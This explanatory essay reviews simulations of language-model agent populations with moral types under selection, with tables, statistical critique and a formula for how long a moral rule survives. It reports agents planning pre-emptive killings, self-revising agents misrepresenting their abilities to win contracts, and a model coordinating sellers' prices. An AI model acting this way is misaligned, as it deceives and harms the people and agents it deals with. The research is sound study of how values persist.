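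An agent older than four with at least 12 health points can have a child, which takes 10 of those points. The child starts with 3 points and inherits its parent's type exactly. The founders start at age 10, so none of them lives through most of the run, and a type lasts only if the founders of that type leave descendants.

GPT-5-mini made the decisions in the 20 main runs. Eight used the baseline settings, with plentiful food, visible moral types and two rounds of messages before each round of hunting and gathering. The other 12 each changed one of these conditions. The table shows how many runs ended with members of each moral type still alive.

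| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One round of messages | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Several types can survive in the same run. All the agents died in one run with scarce food and another with fewer messages. Kin-focused agents also survived most often when Zhou and colleagues repeated the baseline eight times with Qwen-3.5 and eight times with Kimi-K2.5.

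Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival and that selection strongly disfavours selfishness. In 20 runs, universal agents survived in 12, reciprocal agents in 10, kin-focused agents in 8 and selfish agents in 4. If the types had been equally fit and the total number of survivals had been the same, each type would have survived in 8.5 runs on average. A given type would then have survived in 4 or fewer runs about 3 per cent of the time, and in 12 or more about 9 per cent of the time. The runs are therefore fair evidence that the selfish type did worse, but little evidence about the order of the other three.

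### Hidden characters

When agents could not see each other's types, universal agents survived in all four runs and selfish agents in none. According to Zhou and colleagues, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative partners for selfish ones and refused to work with them. Universal agents help everyone, so they didn't have to judge their partners, and other agents had no reason to see them as a threat. Kin-focused agents looked cooperative until others noticed that they helped only their families.

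Four runs are too few to establish this. Universal agents survived in 8 of the 12 runs with either baseline settings or hidden types. If hiding the types made no difference, there would be about a 14 per cent chance that those eight included all four hidden-type runs.

The result also contradicts the theory that hidden values leave agents selfish less than it seems to, because that theory concerns strangers who meet once. These agents live in a group of about a dozen and keep written records of what each of the others has done, so an agent that never shares soon gets a reputation. The case studies in the appendix suggest that hiding the types let selfish families last about 30 steps longer in a run of 80 steps. Such families might never be found out in a larger market with shorter relationships.

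When food was scarce, visible types also led to violence. In one run, a reciprocal agent proposed in the first step that the others kill both selfish agents because "they are threats to us". One of the selfish agents then attacked the other, reasoning that other selfish agents were its most dangerous competitors. Both were dead by step 15, and neither had any children. *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, treats attacks among selfish agents as one of two central mechanisms. The preprint calls such killings rare and gives them less weight.

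The reciprocal agent's proposal may be the more worrying part for a developer. Its moral character did well under selection, yet it planned to kill two other agents because of their label, before they had done anything.

### What the rules decide in advance

The selfish type is at a disadvantage regardless of how it treats strangers, because it neglects its children. A newborn has 3 health points and usually needs food from its parent, but Zhou and colleagues prompted selfish parents not to help. They did so because a selfish agent that looked after its children would be hard to tell from a kin-focused one. Yet biologists would regard helping relatives at everyone else's expense as a form of genetic self-interest. The kin-focused type survived in six of the eight baseline runs, partly by benefiting from the universal agents' help while keeping its own surplus for its family.

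The AI counterpart of a family might be a group of copies of one model. If so, the baseline favours copies that look after each other and exploit everyone else, which is not a good moral outcome.

Robbers also gain little in this world. All agents are equally strong, so a robbery succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The robber loses 1 health point on every attempt and takes 3 from the victim if it succeeds, for an average gain of 0.8. A trip to gather plants can bring in more than ten times as much. Selfish agents would probably do better if robbery brought in more, but Zhou and colleagues don't report any runs that vary the gain.

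It is even unclear whether hunters need to cooperate. The animals have about 5 health points on average in the list of settings, but about 13 in the agents' instructions. A successful blow removes 6 points, so a lone hunter could usually kill an animal with one blow at the lower figure but would need three at the higher one. If hunters don't need partners, cooperative agents lose much of their advantage.

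Changes in food supply or communication can also turn a helpful trait into a harmful one. Devotion to family made kin-focused agents the most successful type in the baseline. In a run with only one round of messages, however, a kin-focused agent's health fell from 15 to 5 when it had a child. It gave the child 2 points, failed to find enough plants and starved, and the child died soon afterwards.

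### Single decisions and the effort of thinking

Zhou and colleagues also tested single decisions in smaller games. In one, agents chose whether to invite a partner to cooperate. They combined the four moral types with three strength levels and ran each of the 144 pairings ten times. Universal agents invited everyone, while the other three types preferred universal and reciprocal partners. Kin-focused agents invited universal agents less often than they invited reciprocal agents, reasoning that a partner who helps everyone would have too little time for them. Selfish agents sometimes chose weak partners to monopolise resources later.

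Another game tested whether parents would give health to their children. Selfish parents kept theirs, while kin-focused parents sometimes gave away nearly all they had. In a related test, agents were more likely to save a relative than a stranger, even when prompted to care about everyone. This bias could come from the model's training or from the general instructions, which tell every agent that its success depends on how common its family's genes become.

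A written character doesn't fully determine an agent's values. In the baseline runs, GPT-5 correctly guessed an agent's moral type from its behaviour 89 per cent of the time. This fell to 78 per cent when the agents had no long-term memory, and to 67 per cent when Zhou and colleagues removed all the modules for memory, planning and reflection. In the full version, the model also checks every draft decision against the agent's moral type. This keeps the characters distinct, but it suppresses drift within agents that a developer would want to know about.

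In their preprint, Zhou and colleagues attribute the universal agents' success to a "cost of moral judgment", the time and risk involved in working out whom to trust. They infer this from which types survived and do not measure it. They cite the runs with fewer messages as support, but reciprocal agents survived more often than universal ones in those runs, so the main evidence for their explanation is the four runs with hidden types.

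Neither thinking nor sending messages directly affected an agent's health, but the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that agents used limited the research. At each step, an agent read about 12,000 tokens and wrote about 3,900. A full run used about 55 million, which cost about $38 at GPT-5-mini's prices. If agents had to pay for their own tokens, a character that needs less deliberation would have a further advantage.

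### Learners with moral rewards

*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) studies the opposite case, in which the mix of types stays fixed and the agents' behaviour changes. The agents are small neural networks that learn by trial and error to choose partners and play the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs are the usual ones, except that the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (T) is 4. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent sees the others' last moves and picks one of them to play with.

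An agent's moral type here depends on the reward it learns from. Selfish agents learn from their own points. A utilitarian agent learns from the pair's total, which its cooperation always raises by 2 points. "Kind" agents receive 5 points for cooperating with anyone, and "deontological" agents lose 5 if they defect against a partner that cooperated last time. "Equality" agents want both partners to earn the same. Each of the four moral types has an antisocial opposite, so there are nine types including the selfish one. Tennant and colleagues tested nine populations of 16, each with eight agents of one type and one of every other, and ran each 20 times.

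Cooperation reached about 70 per cent in the populations dominated by utilitarian or kind agents. Most of this cooperation was simply what the agents were rewarded for, since 11 of the 16 agents in these populations had rewards that favour cooperation with a cooperative partner. Selfish agents mostly learned to defect. They cooperated most, nearly 40 per cent of the time, among equality agents, even though equality agents themselves cooperated only about 40 per cent of the time and other populations were more generous.

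The deontological agents show how a moral reward can go wrong when agents choose their partners. They learned to cooperate almost always, but they often picked aggressive partners that exploited them, and cooperation in their population was only about 60 per cent. This may be because their reward penalises them only for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated. To keep learning, each agent acts at random in 5 per cent of games, so it sometimes defects by accident. These accidents bring an average penalty of about 0.125 points per game with a partner that has just cooperated but none with one that has just defected, so an agent can avoid the penalty by choosing defectors.

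Being exploited didn't threaten the deontological agents' survival, because Tennant and colleagues never removed or copied any agents. The exploited agents scored 0 points against a defector while the defector scored 4, so a firm that kept only its highest-scoring agents would soon have dropped them. The study shows how agents with fixed values behave, but not which values would last.

### Strategies passed between generations

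Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, let both the mix of agents and the inherited strategies change. Twelve copies of a model play a donor game over 12 rounds. In each round, one agent in each pair decides how much of its resources to give to the other, which receives twice that amount. No two agents meet more than once, but donors see how their partners have treated others, so cooperation has to depend on reputation.

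After each generation, the six richest agents survive, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies and write their own. This repeats for ten generations. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents scored highest, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Claude groups gradually developed more elaborate ways to punish free riders, and they did even better when agents could give up resources to punish others. GPT-4o groups became less trusting. Results for the same model also differed quite a bit between runs.

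Theory suggests that giving only to partners with a good record is stable against agents that never give if qb > c, where q is the chance of knowing the partner's record, b is the recipient's gain from a gift and c is the donor's loss. Here b is twice c, so q must be above one half. As with Tit for Tat, agents that give to everyone can still spread by drift, which then allows free riders to invade.

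The cause of the cooperation in Claude groups is less clear. Only relative wealth determines who survives, so an agent that gives less than the others has an advantage unless they punish it. But new agents don't simply copy the survivors. A model inclined to cooperate may write a more generous strategy than any it has read. Scores could rise in this way even while selection within each generation favored less generous agents.

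### A control without selection

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, raise this problem with the donor game and add the missing control. Their 20 agents all use Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. The agents multiply and subtract five-digit numbers over 25 rounds. Each agent starts with 1,000 units of money and earns 100 for any answer.

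One market fines agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so they need to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. The other has no fine for mistakes but charges 1 unit for every token an agent writes, so they break even at 100 tokens. Bankrupt agents disappear, and the model writes replacements by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. In the control, two agents chosen at random disappear each round, and their replacements are based on the prompts of randomly chosen survivors. The agents never learn how the market works or how they are doing, so they cannot adapt on purpose.

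The table shows averages over ten runs of each kind.

| | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end | Tokens at start | Tokens at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the control, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points without any selection, perhaps because the model tends to write more elaborate prompts when asked for a variation. This rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it is about half of the 57-point rise in the market with fines. Without the control, an observer could have attributed the whole 57-point rise to selection. The control may somewhat overstate how much accuracy rises without selection, because it replaced 2 agents per round, compared with 0.74 in the market with fines.

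In the market that charged for tokens, selection overcame this tendency. A typical agent at the start lost about 209 units per round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents that wrote less lasted longer, and in eight of the ten runs the whole final population descended from a single founder. Accuracy fell, even though wrong answers were not rewarded, because agents that don't write out their working save money but are right less often.

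If an agent has to think before it can tell whether a deal would harm someone, a market that charges for tokens could remove a moral rule in the same way. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test this, since their original prompt contains no moral rule, but their method would suit the question well. An experimenter could put a moral rule in the first prompt, count how many prompts still contain it after 25 rounds, and compare the markets with the control.

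### Agents that rewrite themselves

Agents can also change without selection, when none are removed or replaced. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a contest by Ying and colleagues (2026) in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. Pilgrim and colleagues also cite Tian (2026), in which a separate language model wrote strategic advice for two sellers, who used it to coordinate their prices.

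Further training can have similar effects. According to Pilgrim and colleagues' summary of El and Zou (2025), agents trained to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting also behaved more harmfully. Such a change is harder to reverse than a rewritten prompt, because the model's weights stay changed even if the original instructions are restored.

Chassang's farms combine selection with self-revision, and a simple calculation shows how much revision a population can tolerate. Suppose agents that keep a rule leave 1 + s times as many copies as the others. In each round, a share μ of the rule-keepers then drop the rule, and nobody rediscovers it. The share that keeps the rule settles at

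1 − μ(1 + s)/s.

If the rule gives a 10 per cent advantage (s = 0.1) and 1 per cent of keepers drop it each round (μ = 0.01), 89 per cent of the population keeps it. If 5 per cent drop it each round, 45 per cent of the population keeps it. If more than about 9 per cent drop it, the rule disappears even though it helps every agent that has it. A developer can raise s by making the rule more useful to the agents, or lower μ by locking the rule.

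### Values that come from training

In all the language-model experiments here that apply selection, the agents in a population share the same model, so selection can act only on differences in their prompts and memories. If training has made every copy equally reluctant to kill or eager to please, that trait's covariance with fitness in Price's equation is zero, and selection cannot change it. A moral population may then look stable because none of its agents ran on a less moral model that selection could favor.

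Real markets do offer such a choice, because firms and users replace one model with another, so selection can act on values that come from training. Vallinder and Hughes's results suggest that models differ in the traits that matter, but each of their groups contained only one model. Claude groups earned more than GPT-4o groups, but in a mixed group, a few GPT-4o agents might have become richer than the Claude agents because they were less generous. In Huynh and colleagues' mixed groups, Qwen spread while more generous models declined when selection was based only on comparisons within each small group.
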